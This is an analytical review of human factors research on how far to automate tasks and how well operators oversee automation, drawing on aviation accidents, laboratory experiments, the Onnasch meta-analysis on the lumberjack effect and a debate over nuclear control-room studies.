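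Operators find it harder to identify a problem when they have lost the feel of the process. In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power in its rightmost engine and began to roll right, and the autopilot turned the control wheel left to counter the roll. The pilot had his hands off the controls while he looked for the cause, so he missed the turned wheel, one of the few signs of what the autopilot was doing. The aircraft eventually pitched down and dropped a wing before he switched to manual control and recovered at 9,500 feet. *Human control of AI systems* cites the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of Rio–Paris flight 447 as other cases in which operators could not work out the cause of the problem or how to resolve it.

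Automation can make operators worse at correcting problems because they lose practice, as Bainbridge described, and because they may take over only once the situation has deteriorated. In 1994, an ATR-72 flying near Chicago had built up ice on its wings, and its autopilot was countering a turn to the right without alerting the crew. When the autopilot reached its limit, it disengaged as designed, and the aircraft rolled sharply. The surprised crew could not regain control. If they had been flying by hand, they would have felt the pull from the start and would not have had to take over an aircraft in such a bad state.

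These accidents make the mechanisms believable, but they can't show how steeply f rises. Sheridan and Nadler collected events that had gone wrong. They didn't count the flights on which a crew caught the same problem in time, or compare levels of automation. They also trace most of the events to fairly simple oversights in hardware, software, procedures or training, which implies that designers can often lower f without reducing automation. On the A300, a display changed from green to amber and a button light went out when the autothrottle disengaged. Other aircraft have flashing or audible warnings that continue until the crew responds. If such a warning halved the rise in f in the first example, from 0.80A² to 0.40A², the best level at a q of 0.10 would rise from 0.45 to 0.90.

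It is harder to say how these mechanisms bend the curve. One answer comes from a formula in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* for the probability that a checking arrangement misses an error:

miss probability = Φ(z − b√I)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, z depends on the false alarm rate the organisation allows (1.645 for 5%), and b is the size of the error. I is the precision of the evidence, which is the sum of a baseline and the contributions of human capability and an automated checker.

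In this example, b and the baseline are both 1, and the human contribution falls linearly from 8 to 0 as automation rises from A = 0 to A = 1. When the automated checker is down and contributes nothing, the probability of a miss is 9% at A = 0, 28% halfway and 74% at A = 1. The second half of the decline raises that probability by more than twice as much as the first, so f is convex. When the checker is working and contributes 16, the same decline raises the probability of a miss only from 0.04% to 0.7%, so an owner who looked at routine results would hardly notice that the staff had lost the ability to do the job.

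Curry and Gai's three steps give the opposite result. Suppose each step succeeds 95% of the time under manual control, and this rate falls in a straight line to 50% at full automation. A rescue needs all three steps, so it fails 14% of the time at A = 0, 62% at A = 0.5 and 88% at A = 1. Most of the increase comes in the first half because the rescue fails if any one step fails. This f is concave, so with a straight-line r the optimum would be at one end. Both calculations start from the same plausible assumption that operators lose touch with the task, so we need measurements of f at several levels to tell whether the middle is best.

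### Sheridan and Parasuraman's rule

Sheridan and Parasuraman's criterion for choosing between a person and a machine as failure detector comes down to an inequality. Let p be the probability of a failure in the equipment under watch, which has nothing to do with q, and let m and α be each candidate's miss rate and false-alarm rate. By the usual reasoning of expected-value decision theory, the machine is the better choice when

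p × (m_person − m_machine) × C_miss > (1 − p) × (α_machine − α_person) × C_false

C_miss is how much worse it is to miss a failure than to catch it, and C_false is how much worse a false alarm is than correctly staying quiet. The left side is the harm the machine prevents by reducing misses, and the right side is the harm it adds through false alarms.

In the earlier invented example, the person misses more failures than the machine (20% against 5%) but raises fewer false alarms (1% against 5%). If failures occur 1% of the time, the machine is the better choice when a miss is more than about 26 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is only ten times as bad, the machine is better when failures occur more than 2.6% of the time. At a 1% failure rate, the machine raises about five false alarms for every true one, even though it is right 95% of the time, because far more of the equipment it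 checks is healthy than failing.

The rule compares a person working alone with a machine working alone, so it can only select one extreme or the other. Sheridan and Parasuraman note that the method can also compare different modes of automation, which would allow it to select a middle level, though the error rates of a person and machine working together are hard to find. Suppose the machine raises alarms, the person confirms or rejects them, and the two err independently at the same rates as when working alone. The pair then misses 24% of failures but raises almost no false alarms. At the earlier costs of $1,000 for a miss and $100 for a false alarm, the expected cost per check is about $2.45, less than for either alone. But if the person confirms every alarm without looking, the pair has the same error rates as the machine alone, and the same expected cost of $5.45.

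*Systems with Human Monitors*, a signal-detection analysis, treats the person and the machine as two noisy channels whose errors partly coincide, rather than assuming the errors are independent. It finds that the pair's performance depends heavily on how the operator's monitoring strategy interacts with the machine's alarm threshold. Designers usually choose the threshold that is best for the machine alone, which is not the best one for the pair. So a designer can't predict how partial automation will perform from tests of fully manual and fully automated operation.

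In *Adaptive Automation*, Inagaki (2003) reports a simulation of an emergency procedure for a ruptured steam-generator tube in a nuclear plant. He and two colleagues varied the reliability of the operators and the automation and compared levels 5, 6 and 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Level 6, at which the computer acts unless the operator vetoes it, had the shortest expected completion time. Level 7, at which the computer acts and then informs the operator, was best for mental workload. The middle level was therefore the fastest, but the study compared only three neighbouring levels and used simulated operators.

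### When failures become rare

So far we have changed q and kept f the same, which is why a more reliable machine always favours more automation. But an operator who seldom sees a failure has less reason to look for one, and in that case f depends on q as well as on A.

Improving a machine can increase harm even when the operator isn't lazy. Suppose that checking a case takes $3.50 of an operator's time and raises the chance of catching a machine failure from 10% to 80%, and that a missed failure costs $100. Checking is worthwhile only if the machine fails on more than 5% of cases. At a failure rate of 6%, the operator checks, and 12 failures per 1,000 cases get through. If the machine is then improved so that it fails on only 4% of cases, the operator sensibly stops checking, and 36 get through. The total cost per case drops from $4.70 to $3.60 because nobody spends time on checks, but the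 harm triples. The machine would have to fail on fewer than about 1.3% of cases for the system to be safer than it was originally.

This effect is limited, since an operator can't do worse than miss every failure. In the first example with a q of 0.01, full automation would then have a hazard of only 0.030, compared with 0.100 for manual work. When all errors are equally harmful, a sufficiently reliable machine therefore makes full automation safer than manual work, even if the operator catches nothing. This may not hold when errors on the failure cases do more harm than other errors. If they do ten times the harm, full automation with an operator who catches nothing has a hazard of 0.120, compared with 0.109 for manual work.

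In the last study of *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (2018), a doctoral thesis in psychology, participants made judgments with an aid that was right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. They did better with either of the more reliable aids than with the 60% one, but they came closest to the best possible use of the aid when it was poor. The thesis attributes this to the best strategy with a very poor aid being easy to follow, since it is to ignore the aid. The result therefore may not show that people slacken as the machine improves. The study also measured overall accuracy with an imperfect aid, which is a different situation from having to take over from a machine after months without a fault.

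That second situation is hard to reproduce in a laboratory. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* describes the problem for driving experiments in which the car stops steering itself without warning. Experimenters have to repeat the failure several times to estimate drivers' responses reliably, but drivers who keep meeting the same few failures become practised at handling them. The researchers therefore used a wide range of failures, graded by how soon the car would leave the road if the driver did nothing. This made each failure less familiar, but failures were still far more frequent than in real driving. A driver who has faced a dozen in an afternoon is probably more alert than one who has faced none in a year. Using the f from such an experiment with the q of a real car in the hazard formula will probably make relying on a standby driver look safer than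 it is.

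## Have intermediate levels beaten full automation in direct tests?

Since the 1990s, human factors researchers have measured how people do the same job at several levels of automation, mostly with students using simulated controls. Such an experiment can show that an intermediate level is best only if it also tests full automation, and several of the best-known experiments don't.

### The two founding experiments

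The case for middle levels rests largely on two experiments from the 1990s. In one (Endsley and Kiris, 1995), people made navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that applies a specialist's rules. The levels ran from no help to full automation. When the system failed, people had to decide alone, so full automation in this experiment included a standby operator. Poor situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and the amount of awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept.

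Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, list this experiment among the evidence for medium automation. But they also report that the group whose decisions slowed most had used a "consensual" expert system, which they compare to an aid that carries out its plan once the operator approves. Such an aid is at level 5, about the middle of Sheridan and Verplank's scale. If their account is right, the experiment supports keeping people involved in decisions, but it doesn't show that every intermediate level will do.

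The other founding experiment, reported in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999), tested ten levels of automation. Thirty people played a game that imitates the demands of air traffic control or process control. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) apparently describes the same experiment and gives more of the results for each level.

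In the game, coloured boxes drift at different speeds towards a deadline at the centre of the screen. The player receives a reward for eliminating a box and a penalty for each one that reaches the deadline. There are too many boxes to eliminate them all, so the player needs a strategy. Endsley and Kaber divided the work into monitoring the screen, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. Player and computer share the monitoring at every level of automation except the first, where the player does it alone, and the last, where the computer does.

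| Level | Generates options | Selects | Implements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual Control | Player | Player | Player |
| 2. Action Support | Player | Player | Both |
| 3. Batch Processing | Player | Player | Computer |
| 4. Shared Control | Both | Player | Both |
| 5. Decision Support | Both | Player | Computer |
| 6. Blended Decision Making | Both | Both | Computer |
| 7. Rigid System | Computer | Player | Computer |
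| 8. Automated Decision Making | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory Control | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full Automation | Computer | Computer | Computer |

The numbering of the levels is partly a convention. For example, the computer does all of the implementing in Batch Processing, but the player does some of it at the next level up.

Each student played four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the automation failed three times at random moments, and the student had to play by hand for a minute. Level 10 was therefore full automation with a standby operator. In the other two trials, the experimenters froze the game three times and asked the student what was on the screen, what it meant and what would happen next.

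Players dealt with the most boxes at Action Support and Batch Processing, where the computer helped carry out a strategy that the player chose. They did considerably better at these levels than under manual control, and better than at levels where the computer also helped with strategy. The most boxes got through under manual control, and the fewest at Rigid System and Automated Decision Making. Intermediate levels therefore did best on both routine measures, but the best levels were nearer manual control for the first measure and nearer full automation for the second.

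Endsley and Kaber also found that performance was significantly worse when the player and computer generated options together than when either did it alone. A designer who took "intermediate" to mean sharing every function would therefore have built one of the poorer systems.

After a failure, players recovered faster and dealt with more boxes if they had been doing part of the work themselves. They did worst after Batch Processing and Automated Decision Making, in which they had queued boxes in advance for the computer. Kaber and Endsley suggest that these players were thinking about future boxes and ignoring the present state of the game. Batch Processing ranked near the top during normal operation but near the bottom after a failure. Action Support, which is only one step above manual, did well in both conditions.

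The awareness results do not fit the out-of-the-loop theory well. Awareness differed between levels only in how well players understood the state of the game, meaning which boxes mattered most and which were finished. Players understood this best at the levels where the computer made the selection or shared in it, including Full Automation. Kaber and Endsley attribute this to players having more time to look when they had less to do. A ten-minute trial may also be too short for automation to reduce awareness, since Bainbridge said people can watch effectively for only about half an hour.

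The routine result also depends on how good the program was. At levels 9 and 10 the computer generates, selects and implements the options, so the score largely reflects the program's performance. When Action Support beat Full Automation, students who had help carrying out their choices outplayed one particular program. A better program would have raised the scores at levels 9 and 10 with the same students, and might have moved the best routine level there. The recovery result doesn't have this weakness, because everyone played by hand during the failures.

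In a doctoral thesis, *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, another thirty people worked with a dynamic control simulation at five of these levels, from Batch Processing to Full Automation, while watching a gauge as a second task. The level had little effect on their workload or on how well they watched the gauge. Both depended more on how much of the time the automation was on.

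### Aids that wait for approval

Manzey and colleagues ran a longer comparison and recorded more of what people did. In their study, 56 engineering students supervised the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. The system automatically keeps oxygen, pressure and temperature within limits until a valve or sensor breaks. The operator must then work out which part has failed, order the right repair, and control the affected system by hand for the minute the repair takes.

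The students trained in one session of four and a half hours and did the experiment in another. One group of fourteen worked by hand throughout. A second group had an aid that diagnosed the fault, and a third had one that also listed the actions to take. The fourth group's aid diagnosed the fault, proposed a plan and, if the student approved, carried it out. The experiment had five blocks of 40 minutes with six faults each. Everybody worked by hand in the first and last blocks. In between, the aids gave 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one.

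With an aid, students diagnosed about 100% of the ordinary faults correctly, against 91% for the manual group. The three aids compare as follows.

| Aid | Time to order the right repair | Time oxygen was out of range | Students who followed the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 28.3 s | 142.5 s | 6 of 14 |
| Diagnosis and list of actions | 28.5 s | 137.6 s | 7 of 14 |
| Acts once approved | 20.9 s | 103.1 s | 5 of 14 |

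The most automated aid was best in routine running, with better oxygen control and faster repairs. It also lowered workload the most, and students who had it improved faster at a side task, recording the carbon dioxide level every minute. Its advantage in controlling oxygen is unsurprising, because only this aid helped with that. Repairs were faster even though all three aids gave the same diagnoses. Students with the most automated aid spent less time checking the diagnoses, and on the most complex faults they tended to skip the last steps of the check. Part of the routine gain therefore seems to have come from students supervising the aid less.

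That saving didn't measurably hurt them when the diagnosis was wrong, though one would expect it to. The differences in the last column are well within chance. With fourteen students in a group, however, the experiment would probably have missed even a true difference of 30 percentage points. Keeping students busy with the repair didn't visibly protect them. Of the 18 who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to reject it. Manzey and colleagues suspect that they looked at the readings without taking them in. In the manual group, 13 of 14 diagnosed the same fault correctly.

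The lower levels' one advantage appeared in the last block. Students who had used either of the two less automated aids now controlled the oxygen by hand better than they had at the start, while those who had used the most automated aid did slightly worse than at the start. The difference was statistically significant when Manzey and colleagues pooled the two lower groups, but they call the evidence weak. There was no such difference in diagnosing faults. The students who used the most automated aid had missed practice at manual control, the one skill the aid had taken over from them.

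None of these results compares a middle level with full automation, because even the most automated aid waited for approval, but they do allow a rough estimate. An unattended version of the aid that acted on every diagnosis would have been wrong on 1 fault in 19, or 5.3%. When students had to approve the diagnosis or act on it themselves, 43% of them let the wrong one through, which comes to errors on about 2.3% of faults. The manual group got about 9% wrong. By this estimate, a person with the aid makes fewer errors than either full automation or manual work, and would still make fewer than manual work until the aid misdiagnosed about one fault in five.

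That estimate flatters the middle in one respect. After a wrong repair the warning light stays red, so a well-designed unattended system could notice and try something else. It would also save the 20 to 30 seconds that students took over each fault. (A second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, with 88 students, used only the most automated aid, so it has nothing to add on levels.)

In an earlier experiment with essentially the same simulation, the higher of two middle levels did better. According to Manzey and colleagues, Lorenz and three co-authors in 2002 compared an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended actions with one that also acted unless the operator vetoed it. Operators with the veto did better by hand after the aid failed completely, apparently because they had spent more time checking its diagnoses. The aid gave them a fixed period in which to object, so they couldn't speed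 up the repair by approving quickly, as Manzey's students could. Manzey and colleagues fairly warn that this time difference and strong practice effects make the result hard to interpret, but it suggests that a detail like who controls the timing can matter as much as the step from approval to veto.

Two more experiments examined what happens when advice is wrong. In 2001, Sarter and Schroeder gave pilots in simulated icing either an aid that identified where the ice was or one that also recommended a response. Both aids helped when they were right, but when they were wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, especially if the aid had recommended a response. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman found a similar pattern in 2007 with military command decisions, where wrong advice hurt performance most when the aid recommended one specific choice. A person still made the decision at every level in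 both experiments, so the results concern how far advice should go, and they favour information over recommendations where advice is often wrong.

### Leaving the pilot to fire

Hancock (2013), *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, compared manual, partly automated and fully automated targeting in a flight simulator. While looking for ground targets to fire at, twelve pilots with an average of 1,183 flying hours also had to follow a flight path and watch five lights and four gauges for abnormal readings. They always did these other two tasks by hand. Under partial automation, the computer found and identified the target and the pilot fired. Under full automation, the computer fired as well.

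Pilots responded to an abnormal light or gauge in 3.28 seconds on average under partial automation and 3.81 seconds under full automation. Hancock takes this as some support for keeping people in the loop and recommends that pilots keep control of the final release of weapons. But in flying, which pilots treat as their first priority, they strayed least from the path when the computer did all of the targeting, more under partial automation, when they had to fire, and most when targeting was manual. The averages printed for manual and automated flying, 1.19 and 1.37, imply the opposite order, but the rest of the paper is consistent about the direction. With twelve pilots, both differences between partial and full automation only just reached statistical significance.

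The middle level did better on one task and worse on another, and its response time wasn't significantly better than in the manual trials. Hancock concedes that it is hard to say how many milliseconds gained in responding to the gauges make up for a given flying error. The pilots' workload ratings did not differ between conditions. Hancock had expected full automation to feel more stressful, since pilots would be responsible for a weapon they no longer controlled. But the trials lasted only four to six minutes, which may have been too short for a difference to develop.

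It's also unclear what kind of full automation this was. Hancock told the pilots to keep watching the targeting system and to report afterwards how many targets it had destroyed correctly. They did this almost perfectly, even though the system chose the wrong weapon for the last target in each automated trial. But they had no way to step in, so they were neither free of the task nor on standby. The counting may account for some of the half-second they lost at the gauges. An unattended system would not need anyone to count, so this gap, the only measured advantage of partial automation, might disappear.

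The recommendation about weapons may still be right. Hancock points out that a decision to fire can become political, and a society may want a person to answer for it regardless of reaction times. The experiment adds little to that argument because each pilot under partial automation had only one wrong weapon choice to catch before firing. Targeting was also so close to perfect throughout that partial automation and manual control did not differ significantly.

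### A robotic arm and a plant on paper

The clearest case of the lumberjack effect in a single experiment comes from Li, Wickens and colleagues (2014), who had 36 people steer a simulated robotic arm like those astronauts use. One form of automation recommended camera views and another helped control the arm's path, and the researchers varied the stage of the task that each supported. As long as the automation worked, people performed better and had a lower workload when it supported later stages. When the path control or the hazard-avoidance system failed, later-stage automation led to severe losses, because the operators, who were there as backup, missed the failure or couldn't recover from it.

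Li, Wickens and colleagues conclude that a medium stage of automation seems preferable. But the latest stage gave the best routine performance, so their preference depends on how bad and how frequent they judge failures to be. Their judgement is reasonable for an arm that might strike a crewed spacecraft, even if failures are very rare. If the same arm were stacking crates in an empty warehouse, where the worst outcome is a broken crate, the same results could favour the latest stage.

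Engineers usually can't build a plant at several levels of automation to compare them, so they estimate how each would perform. In *Automation vs. human intervention*, Haight and Caringi (2007) analysed one automation project to decide how much human input its control system should have. They used a modified form of failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways each component can fail and rate how serious and how likely each failure is. Haight and Caringi insist that the operator should count as one of the components. This lets engineers compare designs before building them, but the comparison depends on how accurately they estimate human error. The case study shows how a firm might look for an intermediate level, but it doesn't test whether an intermediate level is best.

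The table below lists the automation level that did best on each measure in the experiments. The last column gives the highest level each experiment tested and what the person could do at that level.

| Study | Measure | Best level | Highest level tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endsley and Kiris | Awareness | Levels that left people more control | Full automation, standby operator |
| Endsley and Kaber | Boxes dealt with, routine | Action Support and Batch Processing | Full automation, standby operator |
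| | Boxes missed, routine | Rigid System and Automated Decision Making | |
| | Recovery after a failure | Levels where the player did some of the implementing | |
| | Understanding of the game | Levels where the computer selected or helped to select, including Full Automation | |
| Lorenz and co-authors | Work by hand after a failure | Action unless vetoed | Action unless vetoed |
| Sarter and Schroeder | Decisions when advice was wrong | No aid, then information only | Recommendation, pilot acts |
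| Rovira and co-authors | Decisions when advice was wrong | No aid | Recommendation, person decides |
| Manzey and colleagues | Speed, oxygen control and workload, routine | Action once approved | Action once approved |
| | Resisting a wrong diagnosis | No aid; no clear difference between aids | |
| | Oxygen control by hand afterwards | The two less automated aids | |
| Hancock | Flying accuracy | Full automation of targeting | Full automation, pilot watches but can't step in |
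| | Response to lights and gauges | Partial automation, ahead of full but not clearly of manual | |
| | Workload | No difference | |
| Li, Wickens and colleagues | Performance and workload, routine | Latest stage | Late-stage automation, standby operator |
| | Performance after a failure | Earlier stages | |

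## What does the pooled evidence say about a best middle level?

Experiments with a dozen people per group can detect only large effects, so some patterns may show up only in pooled results. In 2014, Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey pooled 18 experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation, including all those in the table above except Hancock's. Their analysis is the main statistical support for the lumberjack effect, and it led them to doubt that a medium degree of automation is best.

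### Ranks in place of effect sizes

A meta-analysis usually averages effect sizes, which measure how large a difference each experiment found. Few of the 18 papers reported them, so Onnasch and colleagues used ranks instead. For each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation, with manual work lowest, and again by result, such as how quickly people found faults. Two conditions shared a rank if the difference between their results was not statistically significant.

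Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. It takes every pair of conditions and checks whether the more automated one also has the higher result. If there are no ties,

τ = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / all pairs

τ is +1 if performance improves with each step through three systems and −1 if it worsens with each step. If the second system does best and the first does worst, performance improves from the earlier to the later system in two of the three pairs and worsens in the other, so τ is +0.33. A variant of the formula allows for ties. Onnasch and colleagues calculated τ for each experiment and averaged the values, giving every experiment the same weight.

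| Measure | Experiments | Average τ | Rose with automation | No clear trend | Fell with automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −0.34 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

All four averages are in the direction the lumberjack effect predicts, but only the benefit to routine performance is well established. Onnasch and colleagues tested only for effects in the predicted direction. Two-sided tests would give p-values of about 0.06 for return-to-manual performance and 0.10 for situation awareness, both above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The workload evidence is weaker than reported. The printed p-value is 0.056, but the test statistic printed with it, −1.28 across 12 experiments, corresponds to a one-sided p-value of about 0.11.

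Besides direct questions about the state of the system, the awareness figure also includes errors such as following wrong advice, which Onnasch and colleagues took as a sign that people had lost track of the situation. That is a reasonable guess, but it builds part of the theory into the measurement. The return-to-manual figure covers only complete breakdowns of the automation.

### From information to action

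Onnasch and colleagues then looked for conditions that made the trade-off stronger. Training, the number of tasks and the kind of participant made no visible difference. The trade-off did seem stronger in experiments comparing automation that only gathers and analyses information with automation that also helps choose an action. In these six experiments, the average τ was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for return-to-manual performance.

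The second figure looks like the strongest result in the analysis, but only two of the six experiments measured return-to-manual performance. Their values are −0.816 and −1, which average about −0.91. The same three researchers, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, ran both experiments. (The six routine values in the table average +0.74, slightly more than the reported +0.68.)

One of the two is the life-support experiment by Manzey and colleagues, and its results don't fit the boundary well. The boundary lies between the aid that only diagnosed faults and the one that also listed actions, but manual control suffered only with the third aid, which also carried out actions once they were approved. Manzey and colleagues called that evidence weak. Ranking the results loses this caution because it counts a small significant difference as much as a large one.

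Some evidence for the boundary comes from outside the return-to-manual figure of −0.90. In the experiments by Sarter and Schroeder and by Rovira and co-authors, wrong advice did the most damage when the aid recommended a specific choice. Neither is included in that figure, presumably because the aids gave bad advice instead of breaking down. Onnasch and colleagues also offer a plausible mechanism. People remember material better when they have produced it themselves, so operators who choose their own actions may keep a better understanding of the system.

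If the boundary is real, it would be a natural place to stop automating, but only for machines within a certain range of failure rates. Suppose automation rises in three steps, from manual work to information, advice, and finally full automation with a standby operator. Each step removes 2 errors per 100 routine cases. The first and last steps each add 4 errors per 100 failures, but the step from information to advice, which crosses the boundary, adds 40. If all errors are equally harmful, stopping at information is best when the machine fails in between one case in 12 and one case in 3. With a more reliable machine, full automation is best, because the last two steps prevent more routine errors than they add after failures. If errors after a failure do ten times the harm of routine errors, stopping at information is best for failure rates between one in 111 and one in 21.

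### Does "no clear optimum" follow?

Onnasch and colleagues conclude that "there is no clear optimum of automation support". Each increase in automation seems to bring some risk that operators will perform worse when they have to return to manual control, so they doubt simple recipes such as "medium is best". Where poor performance after a return to manual control would be a serious concern, they recommend that operators keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions.

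They are right to doubt the recipe, but their results don't rule out an optimum in the middle, because a trade-off can have its best point there even if every benefit comes with a risk. An average τ also can't show that every step carries a risk, since it summarises the whole range in one number.

Tau is also poorly suited to finding a middle optimum because it detects only trends in one direction. Suppose performance at five successive levels of automation is 20, 60, 100, 60 and 20. Between pairs of levels, performance rises with automation in four, falls in four and ties in two, so tau is zero. The analysis would record this as "no trend", although performance peaks at the middle level.

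Endsley and Kaber's box game is a similar case. Intermediate levels did best on both routine measures, but the analysis merges such measures into one ranking and gives the experiment a τ of +0.64 for routine performance, as if more automation were generally better. For performance after failures, τ is +0.03, although two neighbouring levels, Action Support and Batch Processing, had very different results. The order of the levels mattered less in this game than what the player did at each one, and τ can reflect only the order.

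The analysis also can't measure how much performance changes. A step that prevents 1 error per 100 routine cases scores +1 for routine performance and −1 for failure performance whether it adds 3 or 30 errors per 100 failures. If there are 19 routine cases for every failure, adding 3 reduces total errors and adding 30 increases them. Onnasch and colleagues say in their introduction that designers should weigh the routine benefits against the harm from a failure times its probability, but they don't do this themselves. They couldn't have done it with ranks, and laboratory failure rates would have been the wrong ones to use anyway.

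### Professional operators

Only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), examined those four separately. The τ values for routine performance are −0.82, 0, 0 and +1, which average +0.05. Of the four, only Metzger and Parasuraman's study of air traffic controllers measured return-to-manual performance, and its τ is 0.

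These values are weak evidence either way. Calhoun and co-authors tested six people new to the task, and Cummings and Mitchell tested three at each level. Such small experiments will often score 0 even when the level matters, because the ranking method treats every non-significant difference as a tie. But the four experiments do show that little of the pooled result comes from people doing their own jobs. Onnasch and colleagues found no sign that expertise changed the trade-off, but with so few experts they were very unlikely to detect such an effect.

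Jamieson and Skraaning had meanwhile run their own experiment, published as *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). Eight licensed crews of three people worked in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a nuclear plant's whole control room. A computerised system helped each crew carry out operating procedures at four degrees of automation, the lowest of which was manual.

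Each scenario began with a test of the system that relieves excess pressure. The crew opened 16 pilot valves and checked that the relief valves closed again, but one relief valve stuck open. A disturbance elsewhere in the plant then triggered the relief system, and an automatic reactor shutdown later triggered it again. Each time, the crew needed to close a second valve, the block valve, before the plant lost too much coolant.

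Jamieson and Skraaning did not find the expected effects on workload or on performance after the failure. Situation awareness rose with automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. They advised designers to be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex work, and wrote that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

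Three of the four researchers behind the meta-analysis replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020). Their main objection is that the failure was in the plant, where a valve stuck, while the procedure system kept working. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the support itself disappears or gives bad guidance. If an aid for managing faults keeps working, more of it might well help.

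Jamieson and Skraaning have since argued for defining failure more broadly. To an operator, automation has failed if a broken sensor gives it false readings or, as here, if a fault in the plant stops it from proceeding to the next step. This seems to describe real accidents well, but experiments rarely cover such cases. Kanaan and Donmez reviewed 164 driving studies in 2024 and found only two that used failures of this kind.

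Even so, Wickens and colleagues are right that the crews never had to cope with losing the system. But this creates a problem for their own lumberjack account. If the procedure system was working normally, the crews' handling of the valve was closer to routine performance, which should improve with automation on that account, and it didn't measurably improve. Jamieson and Skraaning listed the experiment's null result under routine performance in their 2018 paper, but wrote in their 2020 paper that they took no routine measure. Wickens and colleagues also object to this missing measure, because showing a trade-off requires measuring both routine performance and performance when automation fails.

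Wickens and colleagues also question the measure of awareness. After each scenario, operators rated how important eight process parameters had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with those of experts. But an operator can know that a valve's state matters without knowing whether the valve is open, as Wickens and colleagues point out. The timing is also a problem, because by the end of a scenario a crew may have worked out what it had failed to understand at the critical moment. Jamieson and Skraaning answer that the stuck valve kept recurring, so operators had to keep track of it, and that Onnasch and colleagues had themselves accepted very indirect measures of awareness. The complaint about double standards is fair, but it doesn't make the ratings a good measure, so the finding that awareness rose is weak evidence against the lumberjack effect.

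The operators themselves, however, reported more out-of-the-loop problems as automation increased. Wickens and colleagues think that Jamieson and Skraaning dismissed this too easily. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that the crews may have disliked an unfamiliar system. Both could be true. Operators may also notice that they are losing track of what the system is doing before it shows in a handful of trials.

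The remaining dispute is about sample size, because with eight crews in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference in performance. In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusions and added data from two further scenarios. They calculated that this gave the test a statistical power of 0.94, meaning a 94% chance of detecting an effect of the size they assumed. The degree of automation still had no significant effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). The added data resolve much of the objection about sample size, but not the problem that a relief valve stuck in every original scenario, so crews had reason to expect it after the first. Jamieson and Skraaning report that crews still varied widely in whether and when they found the right response, so at least the task had not become trivial.

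On balance, this experiment doesn't refute the lumberjack effect, and the meta-analysis doesn't establish it for professionals. Neither is evidence for a middle level of automation. If the degree of automation made no difference to how experts perform, the hazard curve would be flat and the choice of level would depend on wages and equipment, but a null result from eight crews is not enough to show that it makes no difference.

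Later nuclear research has produced mixed results. Tao compared paper, electronic and computer-based emergency procedures and found the familiar trade-off: high automation brought good performance and lower workload but poorer situation awareness. Hall and colleagues (2023) found some performance benefits for computer-based procedures that displayed plant indicators but not controls. This result for an intermediate design is the closest any of these nuclear studies comes to finding a best middle level. But the operator would still have to use the controls if they were built into the procedure, so the result concerns how much to put on a screen, not whether a person should be there. Schreck, Matthews and colleagues (2025) studied workload during a simulated emergency at only two levels of automation, so their experiment could not show that a middle level beats both extremes.

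We may still learn something about experts from experiments on students. The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, ran three large experiments in which novices did common control-room tasks, then checked the findings with formerly licensed operators in a full-scope simulator. A similar check on levels of automation would be more useful than further debate about whether student results apply to experts. It should also vary the displays. Wickens maintained in a 2021 talk for NASA that transparent displays, which make clear what the automation is doing, can reduce the harm when highly automated systems fail. The meta-analysis found no such pattern, but it included too few experiments to rule one out.

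### What it would take to draw the curve

The meta-analysis ranks systems but does not measure the distances between them, and a hazard curve needs both. None of the 18 experiments compared heavy automation of an early stage with light automation of a late one, so the meta-analysis did not have to rank such a pair.

Such comparisons are common with real equipment. Jamieson and Skraaning cite an American aviation working group which found that several airlines had first defined fixed levels of cockpit automation. With experience, the airlines decided that this assumed "a linear hierarchy that does not exist", because pilots switch on the autopilot, automatic throttle and other functions in many combinations. They then let pilots choose a suitable combination. The share of review hours saved may be a good enough scale for a loan office, but for a cockpit, researchers may have to estimate the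 hazard of each combination separately instead of fitting a single curve.

The height of the curve depends on exposure, meaning how often people use each level. Suppose a database holds 400 incidents from highly automated systems and 100 from lightly automated ones. If the highly automated systems were deployed 40,000 times and the others 1,000 times, the incident rates are 1% and 10%, so the highly automated systems are safer despite having more incidents. Missing exposure data also weakens arguments from accidents. Wickens and colleagues note that aviation reports often cite lost awareness as a cause, and by one classification it played a part in 15 of the 26 automation-related accidents and incidents that Gawron listed in 2019. This shows that trained crews do lose awareness, but the list, like Sheridan and Nadler's, leaves out the flights that ended well.

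Researchers also need records of near misses, the failures that somebody or something caught in time, to work out what share of failures lead to harm. Thirty harmful failures are 75% of all failures if there were 40, but only 5% if there were 600. Aviation has a well-developed system for confidential reports, while Srivastava and Sah note that medical AI and content moderation have less standardised ones. Even a good reporting system could distort the curve, because people can only report failures they notice. In a highly automated system, a failure that does no harm may leave no trace, which would make the share that ends in harm look too large.

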